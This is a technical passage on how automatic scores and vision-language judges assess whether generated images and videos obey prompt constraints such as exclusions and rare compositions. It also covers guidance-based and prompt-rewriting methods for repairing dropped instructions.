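CLIPScore is poor at detecting violations of exclusions and logical rules because it compares the whole prompt with the whole picture in one step. Other scores test the prompt's requirements more directly. Some use a vision-language model to answer questions about the picture or to grade it as a whole, and others use object detectors with fixed rules.

The prompt "five objects, at least two red, none a sphere", which combines examples from *LogicVal*, can illustrate all of these scores. If a generator returns two red cubes, a red cylinder, a blue cube and a green sphere, the picture meets the first two requirements but breaks the third.

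### Questions about the picture

An early question-based score, *TIFA* (2023), uses a language model to turn each prompt into questions with expected answers. A second model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. For the example, the questions might be "Are there five objects?", "Are at least two objects red?" and "Is any object a sphere?", with expected answers yes, yes and no. The picture would score 2 out of 3.

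VQAScore, from 2024, asks a model a single question, whether the image shows the prompt. The score is the probability the model gives to the answer "Yes", so it records how certain the model is. But the question contains the whole prompt, including "none a sphere", so a low score does not show which requirement failed.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, introduced, combines the two approaches. Templates generate both the prompts and the questions, so no requirement goes unchecked, as can happen when a language model writes the questions. For each question $i$, the score takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the expected answer. It then averages the $N$ probabilities in one of two ways:

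$$\text{AM} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_N}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how much of the prompt the picture satisfies. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to show whether the picture satisfies the whole prompt. The table compares them using invented probabilities: the model gives the expected answer 0.95 when a requirement is met and 0.05 when it is broken.

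| Requirements | Broken | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The second row is the picture with the green sphere. Its arithmetic mean is still 0.65, because the two correct answers make up for most of the wrong one. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, so one low value pulls down the whole score. If that value were 0, the score would be 0, like the product of feature scores in the first section.

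With ten requirements, however, even the geometric mean can still be 0.71 when one requirement clearly fails, with a probability of 0.05. Ten uncertain answers with a probability of 0.71 each would produce the same score. The lowest probability would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.05 in the first and 0.71 in the second.

To test the score, Kamath and colleagues had people check every requirement in images from eight generators. With the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the geometric mean separated correct from incorrect images with an AUC of 0.945. The arithmetic mean reached 0.930, VQAScore 0.924 and TIFA 0.916.

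The geometric mean ranks images well, but it overstates how often they are correct. Human raters judged that 31.0% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met the whole prompt, while the average geometric mean was 44.6%. The average was higher than the human figure for all eight generators, so subtracting it from 1 does not give the violation rate.

Earlier comparisons were less favorable to question-based scores. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon and colleagues, 2024) found that TIFA and similar scores did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors that occurred naturally in generated images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores with human ratings of 2,400 images and found that no score was best on every kind of prompt. TIFA had the highest correlation on counts (0.526), VQAScore on complex prompts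 (0.638), and ImageReward, a preference score, on shapes (0.520) and textures (0.734). Both studies used older scoring models, and the images in the second came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### How to phrase an exclusion

The prompts in *GenEval 2* contain no exclusions, so these results do not show whether a model can check "none a sphere". Elfatairy and colleagues tested this with the 600 images from their negation benchmark that three annotators had labeled. Eight vision-language judges answered questions in three forms. The first was one question about the whole prompt. The second was a separate question for each requirement, with negated requirements phrased positively. For "a non-wooden bench", the question was whether the bench is wooden, and the right answer was "no". The third was the same but kept the negation, as in "is the bench non-wooden?"

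Agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as follows for six of the judges:

| Judge | One question for the whole prompt | One question per requirement | One per requirement, negations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 | 0.502 |
| VQAScore | 0.336 | 0.499 | 0.486 |
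| mPLUG, the model behind TIFA | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.101 |

Splitting the prompt into separate questions improved agreement for all eight judges. Keeping the negation in the questions lowered agreement for all eight, by 0.013 to 0.188 kappa. For InternVL3.5-38B, negated questions removed most of the benefit of splitting, so its difficulty with the whole prompt may come largely from the word "not".

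Improving the question helped much more than using a larger model. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 to the 38-billion-parameter version raised kappa by only 0.005. For the example prompt, the question should therefore be "Is any object a sphere?", with "no" as the expected answer. Wording the question this way requires no extra resources, but it isn't possible with a score that inserts the user's whole prompt into one question.

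### Grades for the whole picture

Many evaluations skip the questions and have a vision-language model grade the picture. *LogicVal* includes such a judge, GPT-4o, which rates how well the picture matches the prompt from 1 to 5 using a fixed rubric. The example picture has the right number of objects and enough red ones, so a grade of 3 or 4 would be understandable, but a picture with four objects and no sphere could get the same grade.

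Kang and Zwicker use two measures from GPT-4o for their rare-composition videos. The compliance score grades how well a clip follows the prompt, from 1 to 5. The violation rate, as before, counts only clips that show the common scene. The two can move in opposite directions:

| Clips | Compliance score | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 3.98 | 37.5% |
| Mochi | 3.84 | 47.3% |
| CogVideoX | 3.19 | 51.8% |
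| Mochi, steered away from the default prompt | 3.04 | 43.8% |

For the last row, Kang and Zwicker used the default prompt as a negative prompt, which the sampler moves away from at each step. This produced nearly black frames. The violation rate can miss such failures, and here it looks slightly better than Mochi's ordinary result, even though the compliance score drops sharply. A low violation rate of this kind is a good result only if compliance is also high.

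Some newer evaluations combine grading with questions. In *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model adds points for questions that the picture passes. In a separate step, it reasons through the picture and deducts points for errors. The model also gives written reasons, which a person can check. Liang and colleagues warn that such models hallucinate, for instance by accepting misspelled text in a picture as correct.

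### Detectors, rules and a logic solver

Another approach uses vision models only to find and describe objects, and leaves the verdict to fixed rules. The pipeline of Elfatairy and colleagues has four components:

- RF-DETR-XL, an object detector, finds the objects that the prompt names.
- SAM 2 traces the outline of each object.
- SigLIP 2, an encoder of the same general type as CLIP, compares the cut-out object with a list of colors or materials.
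- Depth-Anything V2 estimates which objects are closer to the camera.

The program then applies rules to decide whether the image meets each requirement. For "the horse is not behind the computer mouse", it confirms that both objects are present, then compares their depths. If the horse is behind the mouse, the image fails, and the record shows which statement caused the failure.

Their rules cover 79 kinds of everyday object, and the only quantity they check is the number of named objects, so they would need to be extended to handle the example prompt. The detector would have to find all five objects, whatever they were. SigLIP 2 would then label each one's color and shape, and new rules would count the red ones and check that none is a sphere.

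This pipeline reached a kappa of 0.720 on the 600 images, close to the best judge in the table above, with about a tenth of that judge's memory. Its settings came from 140 annotated images that appear to be among the same 600, which may inflate the result slightly. A single annotator compared with the other two reached 0.656. The pipeline's higher score doesn't show that it is better than a person, because it was compared with the majority of all three annotators, which is a more reliable standard.

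*LogicVal* describes the whole scene before checking anything. A detector called Grounded-SAM finds the objects, and CLIP labels the color, shape and material of each. This produces a scene graph, a list of objects with their properties and relative positions. For the example picture, the graph would list five objects, from a red cube as the first to a green sphere as the fifth.

A logic solver, clingo, then compares this list with formal versions of the requirements. It counts five objects, three of them red, finds an object whose shape is "sphere", and rejects the picture. The solver doesn't process the sentence itself, so the wording of a negation can't cause it to make a mistake. It can also check rules that are hard to phrase as a simple question about one object, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it".

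CLIP is useful here, even though CLIPScore performed close to chance on the same images. Matching a cut-out of one object to a short list of colors is easier than matching a full scene to a paragraph of rules, and the solver handles the counting and the negation.

### Blatant and subtle errors

The three approaches differ most on the strongest generators. *LogicVal* measured how well each score separated the images people accepted from those they rejected on single-constraint prompts. The whole-picture judge and Soft-TIFA reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.92 for the retrained FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, but only 0.54 to 0.68 for GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The open-weight models' failures included missing or deformed objects and wrong scenes, while the closed models made smaller mistakes, such as reversing a relation.

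This is much worse than the 0.945 that Soft-TIFA reached on *GenEval 2*. *LogicVal* used a different answering model, GPT-4o, but that is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o reached 0.912 on *GenEval 2* as VQAScore's judge. The prompts in *LogicVal* contain harder rules. *LogicVal* also calculates each AUC within one generator, while the 0.945 appears to pool images from eight. Pooling makes the task easier because many of the wrong images come from weak generators and look obviously wrong.

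The solver-based score reached 0.88 to 0.98 on all four models and agreed with people on 91% to 98% of single-constraint images. Agreement is a weak test for Qwen-Image, which satisfied only about 12 of 710 prompts. A program that rejected every image would agree with people 98% of the time, slightly more often than the solver-based score (97%). The score's mistakes were mostly images it wrongly accepted. It made roughly 24 errors on Qwen-Image, so perhaps only a third of the Qwen-Image images it accepted were correct. GPT-Image-2 is a better test because people accepted 58% of its images, and the score agreed with them 96% of the time.

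The scene graphs were often wrong. The complete list of objects matched the human annotation for 74% of GPT-Image-2's images but only 32% of Gemini's and about 15% of the open-weight models'. The verdict can still be correct despite many of these errors, because a mistaken material does not matter to a prompt about color and shape. More errors would probably change the verdict for an image of a real street, with hundreds of partly hidden objects. The tests cover only cubes, cylinders and spheres, and each image had a single annotator, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

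### Judges with the same defaults as the generator

A judge trained on pictures and captions similar to the generator's may share the generator's bias toward common scenes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested this with altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Its five models, all from early 2025, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, 17% of their answers were correct and 76% described the familiar version. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) shows this bias in a model's written reasoning. When asked to count the strings in a picture, the model wrote that a violin typically has four.

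Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which favors judging methods that cut out each object first. Adding the name of the familiar thing to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. A judge of generated pictures is usually given such a name in the prompt, but the prompt also includes the unusual detail, so the net effect is hard to predict.

A judge that falls back on the default can record a violation that did not happen, as with the five-legged dog mentioned earlier. When the generator does return the default, the same bias leads to the right verdict. Shared defaults would therefore inflate violation rates for unusual requests and hide some of the benefit of a repair. The effect reverses when a judge chooses which of two pictures better matches a loosely worded prompt. In the tests by Roy and colleagues described earlier, a small vision-language model preferred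 the familiar but wrong picture in most pairs.

There seems to be no published rerun of the altered-logo test on late-2026 models, but there is newer evidence about how well they perceive images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and miscounting alone caused 23%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. This is far below the 76% for altered objects, but most of the exam's questions have no familiar version, so the figures do not show that models now make this mistake less often.

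Even a small error rate matters when a prompt has many requirements. If a judge answers 97% of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get every answer right for 91% of pictures with three requirements, but only 74% of pictures with ten. The exam uses questions that some earlier model had failed, so a judge may do better on ordinary ones, but many benchmarks use much smaller judges than the exam's top five. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

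More computation is of limited help. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its reliability (the probability that it answers four related questions correctly four times each) rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Taking the majority answer over repeated tries would not be enough either, because about half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

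A second judge is a more promising check. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA twice, once with Qwen3-VL-8B and once with InternVL3.5-38B answering the same questions. Agreement between them rules out some errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that both share. Shared errors do occur. In one group of four similar spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

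### When generators outgrow the judge

A judge that agrees with people today may stop doing so as pictures change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and they measured it on GenEval, a widely used test from 2023 that scores pictures with an object detector and CLIP. At its release, GenEval's verdict matched people's on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues collected three human labels per image for eight generators, including these six:

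| Generator | Correct according to GenEval | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| SD3.5-Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's automatic score implies a failure rate of 24.6% for Gemini, more than three times the 6.9% that people found. GenEval also scores Qwen-Image six points higher than Gemini, though people judged them about equal. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it. The detector recognized a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one generated by Bagel, a newer model, for a bench.

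*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, describes the same problem. Its researchers used GPT-5.5 to re-examine images that GenEval had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted some of them in every category. They did not re-examine the images that GenEval had accepted, so their check could find only images that GenEval had wrongly rejected.

Vision-language judges also drift from human judgment as newer generators appear. Kamath and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When VQAScore used each version as its judge, the scores agreed well with people's ratings on generators older than that version and less well on newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because a question about one object depends less on the look of the whole picture. However, the comparison covers only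 about three years of generators, and Soft-TIFA could show the same decline over a longer period. Kamath and colleagues also advise against closed judges such as GPT-4o, because the company can change or withdraw the model, making the measurement impossible to repeat.

Better generators cause trouble even for a judge whose error rates stay the same. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $\alpha$ the share of correct pictures that the judge rejects, and $\beta$ the share of violations that it accepts. The measured rate is

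$$f = v(1 - \beta) + (1 - v)\,\alpha$$

The published agreement figures for Elfatairy and colleagues' detector pipeline imply that $\alpha$ is 15% and $\beta$ about 12%. If a generator breaks half of its prompts, the measured rate would be about 52%, which is nearly right. If it breaks only 10%, the measured rate would be about 22%, because most pictures are correct and the judge wrongly rejects some of them. A small hand-labeled sample from the generator under test gives estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the formula then gives $v$. Huang and colleagues used such a sample to correct their rates for users' own prompts.

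## What restores a dropped instruction

A successful repair is also evidence about what caused the failure. If a generator leaves the snow out of a snowy beach because the denoiser responds too weakly to "snowy", strengthening that response should restore the snow. The same repair should not help when the words "no vehicles" push the picture toward vehicles.

The simplest repair is to generate again with a new random seed, and any other repair has to beat it. In their guidance-scale study, Kang and Zwicker ran 160 prompts of each type three times on Mochi without any correction. Of the clips that failed in one run, 25.0% of exclusions, 32.5% of rare compositions and 27.9% of timed events succeeded in another.

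### Raising the guidance scale

People usually try a larger guidance scale first. Kang and Zwicker doubled Mochi's scale from 4.5 to 9.0 on 400 prompts of each type. The failure rate on rare compositions fell from 47.2% to 29.7%, and the larger scale repaired 54.0% of the failures, far more than a new seed did. It repaired only 17.1% of the failures on exclusions, fewer than a new seed did. Timed events did not improve either, as described earlier.

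The gain on rare compositions was smaller in a rerun where both clips in each pair started from the same noise, so that only the scale differed. Over 480 pairs, the larger scale repaired 60 clips and broke 31, a net gain of 17.5% of the original failures, compared with about 37% in the main run. Colors also became more saturated as the scale rose.

The benefit depended on demand, which measures how strongly the denoiser responds to the difficult part of the prompt. The larger scale repaired 64.9% of rare-composition failures when demand was above 0.59, but 38.5% when it was below, little better than a new seed. The threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.14.

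Luck could produce part of this pattern. High-demand prompts fail less often, so more of their failures may be accidents that any new seed would fix. To rule this out, Kang and Zwicker subtracted the number of clips that the larger scale broke from the number it repaired, which should leave about zero if only luck is at work. The net gain rose from 17% of failures in the lowest-demand quarter of prompts to 53% in the highest-demand quarter, so demand seems to matter on Mochi.

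CogVideoX responded in almost the opposite way. Raising its scale from 7 to 12 increased the failure rate on rare compositions from 51.8% to 71.8%, although exclusions improved. The larger scale broke 103 rare-composition clips that had been correct. Of these, 33 became blank frames or abstract textures, and the other 70 showed a coherent but common scene, such as a sunrise without the requested stars.

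These results suggest that the explanation, like the advice, does not apply to every model. A larger guidance scale should not have repaired 47.7% of the exclusion failures on CogVideoX if the response to "no vehicles" points toward vehicles. Nor should it have made rare compositions worse if they fail because the response is in the right direction but too weak. The explanation fits Mochi, but Kang and Zwicker recommend measuring the effect again on any other model. They could not run the same test on HunyuanVideo because its training built guidance into the network.

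### Steering away from the default

DCR, Kang and Zwicker's correction for rare compositions, changes the direction of the guidance. It needs the default prompt, such as "a tropical beach with waves". At each step, the denoiser makes three predictions, with the request $p$, with the default prompt $p^\circ$ and with no text. Two differences summarize them:

$$g = \epsilon(x_t,t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,t) \qquad\qquad g^\circ = \epsilon(x_t,t,p^\circ) - \epsilon(x_t,t)$$

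Ordinary guidance uses only the first and adds $\Delta = w\,g$ to the prediction without text. DCR also computes what guidance toward the default would add, at a lower scale $w^\circ$. The difference between the two is the drift:

$$a = w^\circ g^\circ - w\,g$$

The drift points from the requested update toward the default one. DCR then checks whether the ordinary update already points partly in that direction and, if so, removes some or all of that part:

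$$\Delta^* = \Delta - \lambda a, \qquad \lambda = \alpha_t\,\frac{\max(a \cdot \Delta,\, 0)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The maximum sets $\lambda$ to 0 whenever the update does not point toward the default. The factor $\alpha_t$ is the schedule described earlier, which reaches 1 at the 80% mark and then returns to 0.

As an invented example, suppose a prediction has two numbers, one for an ordinary sunny beach and one for snow. Let $g = (2, 2)$ and $g^\circ = (7, 1)$, with $w = 4.5$ and $w^\circ = 3$, the values used on Mochi. The ordinary update is (9, 9) and the drift is (12, −6). At full strength, $\lambda$ is 54/180 = 0.3, and the corrected update is (5.4, 10.8), which gives snow twice the weight of the sunny beach.

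Rearranging the formula makes DCR easier to compare with simpler methods. As with the sandcastle prompt, the request's effect $g$ splits into the default's effect $g^\circ$ and the effect of the difficult part, $g - g^\circ$. The methods multiply these two parts by different amounts:

| Method on Mochi | Multiplier for the default scene | Multiplier for the change to snow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 4.5 | 4.5 |
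| Larger guidance scale | 9 | 9 |
| Default as negative prompt | 1 | 4.5 |
| DCR | 4.5 + 1.5λ | 4.5 + 4.5λ |

A larger scale leaves the balance between the two parts unchanged, while DCR shifts it toward the snow. This may be why DCR also worked on prompts with low demand, where a larger scale did little.

The table also suggests why using the default prompt as a negative prompt produced the nearly black frames mentioned earlier. A negative prompt's prediction replaces the one made without text, so guidance no longer amplifies anything the two prompts share. The multiplier on the beach and the waves drops from 4.5 to 1. In the invented example, the update becomes (−15.5, 5.5), which pushes strongly away from the beach. A negative prompt also has no gate or schedule, so it acts at full strength from the first step. Kang and Zwicker likewise attribute the damage to the loss of shared content.

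DCR reduced Mochi's violation rate on rare compositions from 47% to 31%, as judged by GPT-4o. The improvement was largest for conflicts of material or state, such as a wet fire, where the rate fell from 72% to 18%. It was smallest for unusual times of day, such as a rainbow at night (46% to 40%). With DCR, generating a clip took 192 seconds instead of 114.

### Why DCR still fails on 31% of prompts

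To study the remaining failures, Kang and Zwicker generated new clips for the 124 prompts that had failed with DCR and watched them all. In 72 of the new clips, the composition was still wrong. They assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Clips | Most common in |
|---|---|---|
| The correction removed content that both prompts share | 21 (29%) | unusual attributes and settings |
| The correction acted, but too weakly to replace the default | 18 (25%) | sparse crowds |
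| The correction barely acted | 17 (24%) | unusual times of day |
| The clip showed a common scene other than the default prompt's | 9 (12%) | unusual attributes |
| Other | 7 (10%) | |

The two largest groups need opposite changes. A stronger correction might repair the second group, but it would probably remove even more shared content in the first. For example, the default for "a kitchen in the middle of a highway" is "a kitchen inside a house", so if the drift includes the kitchen, removing the drift removes the kitchen too.

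The order of the rules also affects these counts, because each clip counted only toward the first cause that matched, and two rules came before the one for a wrong default. Regardless of which rule matched first, 42 of the 72 clips showed a scene other than the default prompt's. The 12% may therefore understate how much a better guess at the model's default would matter.

### Corrections for exclusions and timed events

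NEGATE, by Kang and Lin, uses a similar projection for exclusions. A grammatical parser first extracts the excluded words, such as "vehicles". The denoiser makes a prediction from those words alone, and subtracting the prediction without text gives a direction $n$ toward vehicles. NEGATE then limits how far the guidance update may point that way:

$$n \cdot \Delta^* \le b_t$$

If the ordinary update already meets this limit, NEGATE leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change needed to meet it. The limit $b_t$ starts loose so that the scene can take shape, and tightens to 0 by the end.

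On Mochi, NEGATE reduced the violation rate for exclusions from 36% to 23%. Putting the same excluded words in an ordinary negative prompt raised it to 42%. The strength and timing of the correction therefore matter, as well as knowing which content to avoid. Kang and Lin also showed clips for eight prompts to 50 people, who preferred NEGATE over three uncorrected models in 77.5% of the votes. Eight prompts are too few to represent exclusions in general, but this result does not depend on an automatic judge.

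TPD, the correction for timed events, compares the model's prediction for the full request with its prediction for a version that omits the late event. It amplifies the difference, mainly in the late frames, and reduced Mochi's failure rate from 49.5% to 32.3%.

Kang and Zwicker then applied every method to every type of prompt. In the table, the first number is the share of failed clips that the method repaired, and the second is the share of correct clips that it broke:

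| Method on Mochi | Exclusions | Rare compositions | Timed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATE | 50.0% / 7.5% | 47.6% / 15.2% | 26.3% / 27.2% |
| DCR | 24.0% / 13.8% | 69.8% / 28.9% | 33.3% / 24.3% |
| TPD | 25.3% / 13.4% | 51.9% / 18.5% | 50.5% / 15.3% |
| Larger guidance scale | 17.1% / 16.5% | 54.0% / 15.2% | 32.8% / 38.6% |
| New seed only | 25.0% / about 15% | 32.5% / about 17% | 27.9% / about 25% |

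The shares broken by a new seed are calculated here from the repeated runs. Between runs without any correction, as many prompts must change from correct to failed as from failed to correct, which determines the share broken. Most methods in the table also changed the seed, so much of the apparent damage is due to chance. NEGATE broke fewer correct exclusion clips than a new seed would. DCR broke more correct rare compositions than a new seed would, so it probably caused some of that damage itself.

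The results support the idea that the three types of failure differ. All four methods help with rare compositions, but only NEGATE clearly helps with exclusions, and only TPD clearly helps with timed events. But DCR's poor result on exclusions is weaker evidence than it looks, because its reference was the default prompt, "a highway at sunset", which never mentions vehicles. A fairer test would have had DCR steer away from "vehicles".

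On rare compositions, DCR and the larger scale reduced the failure rate about equally. DCR's net gain was greater than the larger scale's below the demand threshold and smaller above it. Seventeen prompts, 9% of the original failures, still failed with all four methods. Twelve of them succeeded on CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo without any correction, about as many as expected from those models' ordinary success rates. Switching models is therefore a reasonable last resort.

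When Kang and Zwicker applied NEGATE, TPD and the larger scale to rare compositions, each repaired about half of the failures, according to the judge. The clips' average CLIP similarity to the default prompt changed by at most 0.004, so an evaluation that relied on it would have missed the improvement.

### Rewriting the prompt

The corrections above need access to the denoiser's predictions, which closed systems do not provide. NEGATE and DCR also depend on identifying which content to steer away from. Rewriting the prompt does not require access to the predictions, but the rewriter still has to identify what does not belong in the picture.

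Huang and colleagues tested two rewriters, one from Qwen-Image and one from Ideogram, on five open-weight generators. On prompts with exclusions, mental states and figures of speech, Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the over-realizations and Qwen's removed 21%. To find out why, the researchers checked what each rewriter did with the word for the unwanted object:

| Prompts | Rewriter | Deletes the object | States that it is absent | Only mentions it | Describes it as visible |
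|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Ideogram | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Exclusions | Qwen | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Hidden objects | Ideogram | 10% | 2% | 44% | 45% |
| Hidden objects | Qwen | 0% | 1% | 42% | 56% |

Deleting the object made most of the difference. Across all situations, 2% of the images were over-realizations when the rewriter deleted the object, 38% when it said the object was absent, and 60% when it merely mentioned the object. This agrees with the earlier finding that naming an object can cause the generator to draw it.

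Deleting the object works only if the scene would not normally contain it. Removing "with no vehicles" from "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" leaves the default prompt, "a highway at sunset", and the generator may still add cars. Huang and colleagues left eight such prompts out of the analysis, including one that excludes a keyboard beside a laptop. For these prompts, the rewriter would have to describe what should be there instead, such as an empty road surface.

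Neither rewriter helped with hidden objects. Deleting the object from the prompt would usually have worked here too, since a closed jar looks the same whatever is inside. But the rewriters rarely did this, and they often added phrases such as "visible through a gap in the lid". Qwen's rewriter increased the failure rate on all five generators, to between 84% and 91%, while Ideogram's barely changed it. Some prompts have no word to delete. For example, if a prompt describes a student listening to a lecturer, the student should face the lecturer, but the generator may turn the student toward the camera.

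With Ideogram's rewriter, the open-weight generators broke at most 11% of the templated exclusions, close to the closed systems' 2% to 12%. The closed systems' advantage on these prompts could therefore come mainly from rewriting, but outsiders can't check this for GPT-Image and Nano Banana because their rewritten prompts are hidden. Showing these prompts would also let users see when a rewriter had dropped a word such as "snowy".

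### Checking the picture and trying again

Another approach is to check each requirement after the picture exists and revise the prompt if something is wrong. Kovalev, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, describe such a loop, which works with any image generator:

1. A language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and puts them in order, so that "Is there a cat?" comes before "Is the cat red?" It also rewrites the prompt to make it clearer.
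2. The generator draws a picture.
3. A vision-language model answers the questions and gives a short reason for every "no".
4. The language model edits the prompt to address the failed questions, and the generator tries again.
5. The loop keeps the picture with the most "yes" answers. It stops when every answer is "yes" or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

On DSG-1K, a standard set of prompts, two rounds increased the share of questions answered "yes" for all five generators:

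| Generator | Single picture | With CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 78% | 86% |
| FLUX-Dev | 77% | 87% |
| Qwen-Image | 86% | 95% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 88% | 92% |
| FLUX-2 Pro | 88% | 93% |

For Qwen-Image, the loop also included two rounds of editing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so part of that gain may come from a second image model.

The real improvement is probably smaller than the one in the table. The same small model, GPT-5-nano, checked the pictures inside the loop and scored the final results. If it wrongly accepts a picture, the loop keeps it and the final score repeats the mistake. CRAFT could also choose between two pictures, while the baseline had only one. Letting the baseline choose the better of two pictures made from the original prompt would show how much the revisions add. The figures are also shares of questions, so they do not show how many pictures met the whole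 prompt.

Kovalev and colleagues' cost estimate is also incomplete. Their figure of about \$0.0024 for two added rounds covers the language and vision models but not the cost of generating the extra pictures.

Even with unlimited attempts, the checker's accuracy limits such a loop. Suppose the loop simply draws new pictures until the checker accepts one. With $v$ again for the violation rate, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the checker's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, the chance that the accepted picture is correct is

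$$\frac{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha) + v\beta}$$

With the error rates estimated earlier for a good detector pipeline, 15% and 12%, a generator that fails half the time would end up with a correct picture 88% of the time. For a generator that fails 90% of the time, this drops to 44%, because most of the pictures that reach the checker are wrong. Revising the prompt can raise these limits by making violations rarer. Defaults shared by the generator and checker lower them, since a checker biased toward four-legged dogs may accept the same wrong picture every time.

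CRAFT's stopping rule could make checks of exclusions less reliable. The rule requires every answer to be "yes", so an exclusion needs a question such as "Is the road free of vehicles?", and judges are less reliable when the question contains the negation, as described earlier. Allowing "no" as an expected answer would avoid this.

If a loop of this kind runs out of rounds before it repairs the picture, it still leaves a list of failed questions with a reason for each. A product could show that list beside the picture, so the user at least learns that the snow is missing.
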